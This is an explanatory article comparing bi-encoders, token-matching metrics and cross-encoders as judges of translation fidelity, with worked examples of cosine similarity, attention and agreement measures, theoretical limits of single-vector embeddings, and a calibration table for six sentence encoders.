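# Bi-encoders and cross-encoders as judges of translation fidelity

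## How bi-encoders and cross-encoders score a pair of sentences

Translation fidelity is the degree to which a translation states what its source states, with nothing added, dropped or changed. The term goes back at least to the 1966 ALPAC report, an early US review of machine translation. Its committee proposed rating translations for "intelligibility" and "fidelity", as Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) recount in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Researchers today usually speak of fluency and adequacy instead.

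A translation can be fluent but unfaithful. The Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" means "We don't speak Italian". *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) pairs it with "I don't speak Spanish!", which is fluent English but has the wrong speaker and the wrong language. Real errors are often subtler. *Are References Really Needed?* (Rei, Farinha et al., 2021) describes a Chinese sentence about designing a car for blind people that was translated into English as a plan for "a car for blind driving".

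Software that detects such errors usually has only the source and the translation to work from, because nobody has written a reference (a human translation of the same source). Researchers call this task quality estimation. One common method is the bi-encoder, which turns each text into a single list of numbers and compares the two lists. Another is the cross-encoder, which takes both texts as one input and outputs a score for the pair. Two other designs fall between these.

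Most of the evidence concerns translation between human languages, but some concerns translation into English from a query language, a formal notation for putting questions to a database. *Q-NL Verifier* (Schwabe, Siebel and colleagues, 2025) uses the query language SPARQL. One query is for the body of water that borders the Aleutian Islands and has the Los Angeles River as a tributary. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept the right names but reversed the relation between them, translating the query as a question about a body of water that is a tributary of the Los Angeles River.

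All four designs start from a transformer encoder, a type of neural network. The encoder splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, each token's embedding becomes a weighted mix of information from all the tokens in the same input. This operation is attention:

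attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the token embeddings, and d is the length of the transformed vectors. The product QKᵀ holds one number for every pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns each row into weights that add up to one. A token's final embedding therefore depends on its context, so "bank" has a different embedding beside "river" than beside "loan". The context includes only tokens in the same input, and the designs differ mainly in whether they put the source and the translation in one input.

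### Bi-encoder with cosine similarity

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, set out what became the standard recipe. The encoder processes the first sentence alone and produces one embedding per token. A pooling step combines these into a single vector. Reimers and Gurevych tried three kinds of pooling (the embedding of a special first token, the maximum in each position, the average) and made the average their default. The same encoder, with the same weights, then does the same for the second sentence. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

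cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. For u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1), the top is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, each vector has length √5, and the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Real vectors have many more positions, with 768 in the bi-encoder of Schwabe and colleagues.

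The cosine has no parameters to train, so the encoder must learn to place similar meanings in similar directions. An encoder with only general pre-training does this poorly. Reimers and Gurevych trained theirs further on about a million sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. For translation, the encoder must also place different languages in one shared space. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) compares five multilingual models, including LaBSE, which learned to do this from a training objective that pulls translated sentence pairs close together. Tokens of the source never attend to tokens of the translation, and the cosine compares the two texts only after pooling has reduced each to a fixed-size vector.

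### Separate encoding with a trained head

COMET, a family of translation metrics from the company Unbabel, also began with separate encoding, but replaced the cosine with a small trained network. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes the original version, in which the encoder processes the source, the translation and a human reference one at a time, and average pooling gives one vector for each. The small network, or head, receives a combination of these vectors and predicts a quality score. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's predictions and human ratings.

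The 2020 model needs a reference, and its head takes a vector of six parts. For checking a translation against its source, the relevant version is the reference-free COMET-QE of 2021. With s for the source vector and t for the translation vector, its head takes four parts:

[s; t; |s − t|; s*t]

The semicolons mean that the vectors are joined end to end, |s − t| is the absolute difference in each position, and s*t is the product in each position. For s = (1, 2) and t = (2, 1), the head receives (1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2). The last two entries sum to 4, the numerator of the cosine. The cosine gives every product equal weight, whereas a trained head can learn that a difference is a bad sign in some positions and harmless in others. The head still cannot recover information lost in pooling.

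### Token matching

Token matching also encodes the texts separately, but it skips pooling and keeps one embedding per token. The best-known example is BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, *BERTScore*, 2019), which compares a translation with a reference. It first computes the cosine between each reference token and each translation token. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) explains that the metric then averages the highest cosine for each reference token, does the same for the translation tokens, and combines the two averages into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

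Suppose the reference has two tokens and the translation three, with these cosines:

| | translation token 1 | translation token 2 | translation token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| reference token 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The reference tokens' best match scores are 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85. The translation tokens' best match scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.70. The third translation token, perhaps an addition, lowers this average because it matches no reference token well. The F1 score is 2 × 0.85 × 0.70 / 1.55, or about 0.77.

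YiSi-1, another metric that matches a translation softly with a reference, belongs to the same group. So does MaxSim, the scoring rule of the search system in *ColBERT* (2020), which takes the best match for each token of a query and adds these up. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) explains that if a cosine could only be 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise, MaxSim would simply count matching keywords. MaxSim also matches in one direction only, from the query to the other text. In the table above, with the reference as the query, it gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, and the stray third token does not lower the score. If it were used to check translations, with the source as the query, it would catch some omissions and miss additions.

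### Cross-encoder

A cross-encoder joins the two texts, usually with a separator token between them, and runs the encoder once over the joined input. In every layer, tokens of each text can attend to all tokens of the other. With 20 tokens in each text, attention computes a 40 × 40 grid of 1,600 weights, including 800 that link a source token with a translation token, which a bi-encoder does not compute. A small network then turns the cross-encoder's output into a score. In the cross-encoder of Schwabe and colleagues, which was trained on correct translations and deliberately misleading wrong ones, this network is a single layer that gives a number between 0 and 1.

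COMETKiwi, a widely used quality estimation metric that often serves as a point of comparison, is a cross-encoder. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *CometKiwi*, concatenate the translation and the source and pass them to the encoder as one input. The model then forms a learned weighted sum of the encoder's layers and passes the first token's embedding through a two-layer network that outputs the score. Lavie and colleagues also describe it as encoding the translation along with the source, but Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation*, list it among the models that encode the two into separate vectors and feed the four-part combination to a head. The confusion is understandable because COMETKiwi combines the training methods of COMET, which encodes separately, with the architecture of OpenKiwi, an older system that encodes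 jointly. Results for COMET and COMETKiwi are therefore evidence about different designs.

A large language model used as a judge also processes both texts together, because both are in its prompt. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), for example, models receive a source text with its translation and mark the spans that contain major or minor errors. Unlike cross-encoders, most large language models process text from left to right, so a token attends only to what comes before it. If the source comes first in the prompt, the translation's tokens can attend to the source, but the source's tokens cannot attend to the translation.

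### Why bi-encoders exist, and what checking costs

Cross-encoders let every word of one text bear on every word of the other, but bi-encoders are much faster for search. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder has to process all 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 possible pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. A bi-encoder needs only 10,000 encodings, which took about 5 seconds, and then the cosines, which took about 0.01 seconds. Finding the closest match to a new question among more than 40 million on the website Quora would take a cross-encoder over 50 hours, but a bi-encoder with stored vectors and a good index can do it in milliseconds.

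When checking translations, the pairs are known in advance, so each translation needs to be compared only with its own source. For 10,000 translations, a cross-encoder processes 10,000 pairs and a bi-encoder performs 20,000 separate encodings, one for each source and one for each translation. At the speeds that Reimers and Gurevych report, this takes roughly 47 seconds with the cross-encoder and 10 with the bi-encoder. The cross-encoder is about five times slower here, compared with more than 40,000 times slower when all possible pairs must be scored. In principle the gap could be smaller still, because joint processing only doubles the attention work. Two texts of L tokens each need 2L² attention weights when encoded separately and 4L² when encoded together.

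A bi-encoder still saves some computation when many candidates share one text, because it can encode that text once and reuse the vector. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, compared model answers with fixed correct answers. They estimate that reusing the correct answers' vectors for each new model can "almost halve" the running time. The same would hold for ten systems translating one set of source sentences. A twofold or fivefold speedup can matter to the budget of a company that checks millions of segments a day, but the difference between 65 hours and 5 seconds determines whether the job is feasible at all.

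### Human ratings

To find out whether a score tracks fidelity, researchers compare it with human judgments, and they have collected these in several ways.

Semantic textual similarity rates how close two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), a 5 means the sentences are fully equivalent, as with "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin". A 4 allows unimportant details to differ, and a 3 means that some important information differs or is missing. A 1 means the sentences share only a topic, as when one is about a woman playing the violin and the other about a young lady enjoying the guitar. The scale suits sentences that vary widely in meaning, but even a poor translation is mostly about the right thing. In the 2017 data, Spanish translations of English sentences averaged 4.0, against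 2.2 overall. Cer and colleagues also found that the small differences introduced by translation errors are hard to rate.

In direct assessment, a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100. From 2017 it was the official human measure at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, with a focus on adequacy. It is cheap but noisy. Freitag and colleagues found that WMT's ratings, many of them from crowd workers, agreed poorly with those of professional translators who marked individual errors. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, add that direct assessment leans towards fluency, which is a problem when studying fluent mistakes.

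Those professional translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They marked each error, assigned it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and graded its severity. A minor error adds 1 point to the penalty and a major error adds 5. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 best combined stable rankings with the power to separate systems. They give minor punctuation errors 0.1 points and a segment too garbled to annotate 25. Some papers write the penalties as positive numbers and others as negative. An MQM total covers fluency and style as well as fidelity, so a metric that agrees with MQM is not necessarily good at catching changes of meaning, although accuracy errors make up most of the points. They accounted for 2.23 of the 2.99 points per segment for the lowest-ranked English–German system in Freitag and colleagues' data.

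In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark minor and major errors without sorting them into categories, then score the segment from 0 to 100. In examples from Kocmi and colleagues, a German translation that turned chard into lard and collards into cabbages received 17, while a line that used the German verb for entering data where "entered" had a different meaning received 70. The MQM formula ignores length, so a text with two major errors loses 10 points and the same text written out twice loses 20. ESA avoids this problem.

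Human ratings of translations vary widely. When Kocmi and colleagues had two groups of annotators apply ESA to the same English–German translations, one group marked 0.45 errors per segment and the other 1.00. An earlier MQM campaign had found 3.37. No automatic score can agree perfectly with judgments that vary this much.

### Measures of agreement

Spearman correlation is the most common measure of how well a score matches human ratings. It compares only the order of the items. If people rate four translations 90, 70, 40 and 10, and a metric gives them 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93, the correlation is 1 because the order is identical, even though the metric's values barely differ. If the metric's middle two scores were swapped, the correlation would fall to 0.8. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the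 number of items. Pearson correlation measures how closely the values follow a straight line. Reimers and Gurevych consider it badly suited to similarity ratings and report Spearman instead.

When the human judgment is "acceptable" or "not acceptable", a common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good translation scores above a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose two good translations score 0.96 and 0.94, and three bad ones score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92. The good translation scores higher in five of the six good–bad pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. As Zaikis and colleagues note, stretching or squeezing the scores does not change the AUC as long as their order stays the same. They convert each cosine to (cos + 1)/2 to get a number between 0 and 1, which raises the scores but does not separate good translations from bad ones any better.

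Contrastive accuracy is used in experiments with planted errors. Each test item has a source, a correct translation and a copy of that translation with one error, and the metric succeeds if it scores the correct version higher. Kalogeros and colleagues treat scores that differ by less than one ten-millionth as tied, and count ties as failures. They also report the margin, which is the correct version's score minus the corrupted version's.

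Contrastive accuracy is a more lenient measure than the AUC. If the correct translation of one source scores 0.93 and its corrupted copy 0.91, and the scores for another source are 0.88 and 0.87, contrastive accuracy is 100 percent. But the first corrupted copy, at 0.91, outscores the second correct translation, at 0.88, so the AUC across all four translations is only 0.75. In practice, a checker must decide whether a single translation is good enough without a correct version to compare it with, which is closer to what the AUC measures.

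That decision needs a threshold, and precision and recall describe the result. Suppose 6 of 10 translations are good, and 5 of the 10 score above the threshold, 4 of them good. Precision is the share of accepted translations that are good, 4/5 or 0.8. Recall is the share of good translations that the checker accepts, 4/6 or 0.67. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Schwabe and colleagues, who use a threshold of 0.5, word their definition of precision differently, as how many wrong translations the verifier identified as wrong. That would be 3/4 in this example. However, their numbers fit the usual definition, because about 9 of GPT-4o's 300 translations were wrong, and no whole number out of 9 gives the precision of 0.98 that they report.

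## What one vector per sentence loses in theory

The cosine compares two sentences only after pooling, so information missing from the pooled vectors cannot affect the score. The vectors may also contain information in a form that barely changes the cosine. How much is lost depends on the encoder.

### A toy encoder

Suppose an encoder gives each word the same vector in every sentence and represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors. Let "the" be (1, 1), "dog" (4, 0), "bit" (1, 2) and "man" (0, 4). The five words of "the dog bit the man" add up to (7, 8), so their average is (1.4, 1.6). "The man bit the dog" contains the same five words, so it has the same average, and the cosine between the two sentences is 1. The two averages would be equal for any choice of word vectors, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

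The same thing happens across languages. If each German word has the vector of its English equivalent, "Der Hund biss den Mann" also averages to (1.4, 1.6), so the faithful translation and the reversed one both get a perfect score. The reversal is a realistic mistake because German also allows "Den Mann biss der Hund", which still means that the dog bit the man, since the forms of the articles mark who did what. A system that follows the German word order too closely will translate this as "The man bit the dog".

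Word order also determines what a negation applies to. "I did not ask him to leave" and "I did ask him not to leave" contain the same seven words, so the toy encoder gives them the same vector.

Adding a negation changes the average of the word vectors only slightly. If all word vectors have length 1 and different words are at right angles, the cosine between "the dog bit the man" and "the dog never bit the man" is √(7/8), or 0.94. For a sentence of twenty different words it is √(20/21), or 0.98, so a single "never" matters less in a longer sentence. A faithful rewording of the original is "the hound bit the guy". If the other assumptions hold but "hound" has a cosine of 0.7 with "dog" and "guy" has a cosine of 0.7 with "man", the cosine between the original and the rewording is 6.4/7, or 0.91, which is lower than the score of the negated sentence.

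### What context restores

In a real encoder, context shapes each token's vector, so after a few layers the vector for "dog" can encode whether the dog bit or was bitten. The averages for the two sentences then differ, and their cosine falls below 1.

There is good evidence that transformers rarely lose such distinctions completely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models map different texts to different internal states, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. This does not settle the matter for bi-encoders, because the proof's main results concern the last-token state of models that process text from left to right, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains. They do not directly cover an average over all the tokens. Even when two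 vectors differ, their cosine can still be 0.99.

Reconstructing a text from its embedding measures more directly what one vector retains. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained one model to predict a text from its vector and a second to revise the prediction by comparing its embedding with the target vector, for up to five rounds. With 1,536-position vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, this exactly recovered 24.5 percent of general instructions and 47.4 percent of health-related ones, ignoring capitals and spacing. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long. An earlier attack they cite recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts at its best setting. An exact reconstruction has the right word order, so a single vector can retain much of the word order in a short text. Some of it may come from the reconstructing model, though, which has learned which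 phrasings are common.

A sentence vector can hold information that the cosine does not reflect. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, examined four encoders from the BERT family, representing each sentence both by the average of its token vectors and by the vector of the special first token. In two of the encoders, Electra and DeBERTa, these two vectors had a cosine close to 0 for the same sentence. Yet simple classifiers performed about equally well with either one on a benchmark of linguistic tasks. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions. The cosine does not pick these out because it gives every dimension the same weight.

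Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, distinguished failures caused by missing information from those caused by unused information. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that encodes images and captions separately and compares them by cosine similarity. For many kinds of object X, they ranked photographs by their similarity to "a X" and to "no X". The two rankings were nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. For "no X", a photograph without the object scored higher than one with it only 11.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

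The word "no" did change the caption's vector, in a fairly consistent direction across objects, but the change was too small to affect the ranking. When Alshehri and colleagues enlarged the part of the vector that the object's name did not account for, the figure rose from about 12 to 66 percent. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned, mostly to handle negation better, reached at most 19.0 percent. Text-only encoders do not always do this badly. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), reversing a statement moved the embedding more than restating it did in 29 of 36 controlled comparisons.

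CLIP's score for a caption that combined two objects was close to the average of its scores for each object alone, whether the caption used "and", "or" or "neither". This resembles the toy encoder's behavior, although CLIP's token vectors do depend on context.

### The superposition argument

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that this averaging is not just a result of how CLIP was trained. They ask where an ideal encoder would place its vectors if they were compared only by cosine similarity. Such an encoder should place images and texts with the same content closer together than those with different content, attach attributes to the right objects, represent spatial relations, and represent negation. They argue that an encoder that meets the first requirement cannot meet any of the others.

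The argument starts with a set of M concepts, each with a unit vector x₁, x₂, … , and looks for the best unit vector u for a scene that contains the first two. This vector should be close to x₁ and x₂ and far from the rest, so it should maximise

u·x₁ + u·x₂ − (u·x₃ + … + u·x_M)

If the concept vectors point evenly in all directions, they add up to roughly zero. The sum x₃ + … + x_M is then about −(x₁ + x₂), so the whole expression is about 2u·(x₁ + x₂). It is largest when u points along x₁ + x₂, so the best vector for the scene is the sum of its concept vectors, scaled to length 1.

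The sentence vector then no longer shows which attribute belongs to which object. In this account, the vector for a red car is mostly "car" with a little "red" added, and the vector for a black ball is mostly "ball" with a little "black". Their sum is the same as the sum for a black car and a red ball. This assumes that "red" is as close to "car" as it is to "ball", and likewise for "black".

Negation causes a different problem. By the same kind of reasoning, the best place for "not chair" is directly opposite "chair". But reversing two vectors doesn't change the cosine between them, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are as far apart as "chair" and "penguin". With 11 evenly spread concepts, that cosine is −0.1, while the cosine between "not chair" and "penguin" is +0.1. "Not chair" should be closer to "not penguin" than to "penguin", since most things are neither chairs nor penguins.

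Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, apply the argument to text. Let e(s) be the unit vector of a sentence s. If a sentence expresses two units of content, x₁ and x₂, and has to stay close to both while keeping away from unrelated content, then

e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

The right-hand side is the same for x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. What a checker needs, by contrast, is a gap between faithful and unfaithful versions. For a text q, a faithful version q⁺ and a near-miss q⁻ (a version with a small edit that changes the meaning), Ralev and colleagues write the requirement as

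cos(e(q), e(q⁺)) ≥ cos(e(q), e(q⁻)) + γ

where γ is a fixed positive margin. In translation, q would be the source, q⁺ a correct translation and q⁻ a translation with, say, the roles reversed. They make three assumptions about the system:

- It represents each sentence by one unit vector.
- It decides by the cosine between these vectors and nothing else.
- When it computes the score, it has no access to individual tokens beyond what the vectors contain.

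Their theorem, which they call informal, applies to any encoder that meets these assumptions and keeps sentences close to their parts by some margin. For every such encoder, some pairs of clauses differ only in which attribute goes with which object, in order or roles, or in negation and its scope, but no fixed margin separates them from genuine paraphrases. They infer that any single cosine cutoff will accept some near-misses or reject some faithful versions.

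### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a single margin that works for every pair, but it does not limit how many pairs an encoder can separate. An encoder that ordered 99 of every 100 pairs correctly would be consistent with it. Contrastive accuracy does not require a fixed margin. A cutoff for accepting or rejecting translations is closer to what the theorem describes, but even there the theorem does not determine how often errors occur, and measuring that requires testing actual encoders.

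The derivation also has a gap. It requires only that a sentence be closer to its parts than to unrelated words, so a text about a dog and a man must be closer to "dog" than to an unrelated word. The normalised sum satisfies this requirement, but so do many other vectors. Suppose "dog" and "man" are at right angles to each other and to unrelated words, and one further direction, at right angles to every word, is reserved for who bit whom. An encoder can tilt the vector for "the dog bit the man" 30 degrees from the normalised sum towards this direction, and the vector for "the man bit the dog" 30 degrees the opposite way. The cosine between the sentences then falls from 1 to cos 60°, or 0.5, while each sentence still has a cosine of 0.61 with "dog" and with "man", and 0 with any unrelated word. So an encoder can keep each sentence close to its parts and still distinguish the roles.

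The tilt lowers the sentence's cosine with "dog", which was 0.71 before, so the sentence becomes a slightly worse match for somebody searching for texts about dogs. Encoding order, roles, attributes and negation takes up room in the vector, leaving less for grouping texts by topic. Kang and colleagues tested their conclusion by adding random noise to the vectors, and scenes with swapped attributes still had a cosine near 1. But random noise does not mark a scene's structure systematically, as a trained encoder would have to. The argument is therefore better read as describing a tradeoff for encoders than as an impossibility proof. Ralev and colleagues observed this tradeoff in practice when they trained encoders to push near-misses apart and performance on ordinary search fell.

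The theorem does not directly cover the original COMET design, which uses a trained head instead of a cosine, but such a head can still fail. Kang and colleagues trained a small network on CLIP's joined image and text vectors. It scored 25.4 percent on a four-way test of spatial relations, where guessing gives 25 percent.

Token matching doesn't use one vector per sentence, so the assumptions don't apply to it either, but it can fail in much the same way. With the toy encoder's fixed word vectors, every word of "the dog bit the man" has an exact match in "the man bit the dog", so MaxSim and BERTScore both give the pair the best possible score. Context-dependent vectors reduce this problem, but neither metric checks whether the matched words play the same role in both sentences.

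### When the value of a cosine is arbitrary

Another theoretical objection concerns the cosine score itself. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied a simple linear model of the kind that recommends films. It learns a vector for each user and each film, and predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of their vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine.

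If two films have vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) and a user has vector (1, 2), the predictions are 3 + 2 = 5 for one film and 3 − 2 = 1 for the other. The cosine between the films is 8/10, or 0.8. Dividing the first position of every film vector by 3 and multiplying the first position of every user vector by 3 changes the films to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the user to (3, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0. Scaling the original vectors the other way, so that the films become (9, 1) and (9, −1), raises the cosine from 0.8 to 0.98. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to decide which cosine is right.

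Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on how it penalises large numbers. Let X be the table of which user watched what, and let A and B be the matrices that the model learns, so that XA holds the user vectors and B the film vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

In both objectives, ‖X − XABᵀ‖² measures the prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The top objective penalises only the product of A and B, which the rescaling leaves unchanged, so it permits all of the cosines above. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many dimensions as there are films, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different films exactly 0. The bottom objective penalises the user and film vectors separately, so only one scaling minimises it and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues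 leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

These proofs cover linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems but do not prove it. They suggest training on the cosine directly as one remedy. Many sentence encoders already do this, so the freedom to rescale does not carry over to them unchanged.

A milder version of the problem remains, however. The widely used InfoNCE objective compares the similarity of a correct pair with the similarities of wrong pairs, and adding the same constant to all of them does not change its value. It trains the encoder to rank correct pairs above wrong ones but does not fix what a cosine of 0.9 means, which helps explain how an encoder can rank well while its cosines fall within a narrow band. If the wrong pairs in training combine sentences on different topics, the objective also gives the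 encoder little reason to separate a correct translation from a slightly wrong one.

### The dimension bound

Critics of embeddings often cite a result about the number of dimensions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a search system with n documents in which each query should return k of them. They ask how many dimensions d the vectors need if every possible set of k documents is the right answer to some query, and each right document must score at least 2γ above each wrong one. The answer is

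d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof is a packing argument. Two queries with different answer sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, so one can draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector without any overlap. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)^d times that of a small ball. There can be no more queries than that.

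With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of 2, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 dimensions. Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, with very simple questions ("who likes apples?") whose answers cover almost every pair among 46 documents. Current embedding models did badly on it. Even with only those 46 documents to search, the best model found less than 60 percent of the right answers in its top two results.

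In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They proved that vectors can achieve nearly the best possible margin in a number of dimensions that grows only logarithmically with the number of documents. If any positive margin will do, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, however many documents there are. The bound alone also cannot explain the LIMIT results, since Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version when they optimised the vectors directly.

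The bound has little relevance to checking a translation. It is high when the number of possible answer sets is huge, but a checker only scores one source against one translation. Even if the task were to find each source's translation among a million candidates, k would be 1, and the bound with γ = 0.1 would be only 6 dimensions. Without a fixed margin, 3 dimensions would be enough.

A sentence vector generally has enough dimensions to keep near-misses apart. By a standard packing estimate, a 768-dimensional space can hold more than 10²⁷⁶ directions of which no two have a cosine above 0.9. If an encoder gives a reversed sentence a cosine of 0.98 with the original, it has learned to place the two close together. The tendency of sentence vectors towards the sum of their parts is a more plausible explanation for this than the number of dimensions.

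### How attention compares two texts

A cross-encoder does not have to summarise either text before comparing them. The attention formula from the previous section can be written out for a single token. Each token i has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, which are the rows of Q, K and V. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

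and the output for token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. In a cross-encoder, the sum over m includes the tokens of both texts.

A faithful translation of "Der Hund biss den Mann nicht" is "The dog did not bite the man". If each word is one token, the two sentences and a separator token make 14 tokens. Suppose training has shaped the queries and keys so that the scaled product qᵢ·kⱼ / √d is 4 for "nicht" and "not", and 0 for "nicht" and each of the other 13 tokens. The weight on "not" is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + 13), or 0.81, so the output for "nicht" is mostly the value vector of "not".

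If the translation is instead "The dog bit the man", the input has 12 tokens, none of which matches "nicht", so each gets a weight of 1/12, or about 0.08. The output for "nicht" is then an even blend of the whole input. Later layers can turn the difference between the two outputs into a signal that a negation has no counterpart. The first token can collect that signal by attending to "nicht", and a model such as COMETKiwi computes its score from the first token's embedding. In a bi-encoder, the embedding of "nicht" is the same for both translations.

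A cross-encoder can detect reversed roles in two steps, for example when "Der Hund biss den Mann" is translated as "The man bit the dog". In the early layers, the embedding of each noun can pick up the noun's role from its own sentence, something like "subject of the biting" for "Hund" and "object of the biting" for "dog". In a later layer, "Hund" can attend strongly to "dog" because the two words mean the same. The value vector of "dog" then adds its role to the embedding of "Hund", which ends up with two conflicting roles. The model can check the scope of a negation in the same way, by first encoding which verb "not" modifies and then comparing "not" with "nicht".

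Ralev and colleagues point out that a table of token-by-token cosines shows which words of the two texts match and where, so a reversed sentence leaves a visible pattern of crossed matches. Averaging the table, or taking the best match in each row as MaxSim does, discards most of that pattern, but a small network trained on the whole table can use it.

### What training has to add

The weights in the example above were an assumption, and a cross-encoder's architecture does not guarantee them. A cross-encoder can learn to give almost no weight to the other text until the last layer, or to check only whether the two texts are about the same things. If the wrong pairs in its training data are unrelated sentences, checking the topic is enough to reject them, and training need not produce a finer comparison. It therefore matters that Schwabe and colleagues trained their cross-encoder on deliberately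 misleading translations.

Kang and colleagues computed tables of cosines between the tokens of a caption and the patches of an image, and trained small networks to score the pair from the table alone. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns, scored 62.6 percent on the four-way test of spatial relations. A small transformer trained on the same tables scored 29.4 percent, hardly better than guessing. Although the transformer was built on attention and had all the information in its input, it did not learn to use that information from this amount of training data. Kang and colleagues suggest that it overfitted.

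Weller and colleagues put all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries of the small LIMIT task into one prompt for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered every query correctly. This shows that joint reading can avoid the limits of embeddings, but not that it can detect a dropped "not", because the task is a lookup. The question about apples and the document that answers it, for example, both contain the word "apples".

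Bi-encoders also perform worse than their vectors would allow. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, took the document vectors of existing models on 20 search datasets and used the correct answers to calculate the best query vectors. These reached at least 95 percent recall (the share of right documents found) on nearly every dataset, while trained query encoders rarely got above 50 percent. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial search task that a small neural network can solve perfectly, but for which a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

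On LIMIT, a fine-tuned bi-encoder learned the training queries perfectly but reached a recall of only 0.068 on new ones, although it had seen all the relevant documents in training. A token-matching model fine-tuned on the same queries reached 0.998. Comparing tokens directly made it easy to learn to match a word in a question to the same word in a document.

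## How cosine scores compare with human ratings

Cosine scores put English sentence pairs in much the same order as people do, but the values can lie far from the human ratings. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared both the order and the values for six widely used bi-encoders, using 1,379 pairs from the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Tacheny divided the ratings by 5 to put them on a 0-to-1 scale.

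| Encoder | Expected calibration error | Share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Spearman correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.042 | 17.5% | 0.813 |
| all-MiniLM | 0.084 | 26.9% | 0.819 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.087 | 26.1% | 0.861 |
| bge-base | 0.220 | 41.8% | 0.859 |
| e5-base | 0.354 | 82.6% | 0.864 |
| gte-base | 0.359 | 84.5% | 0.854 |

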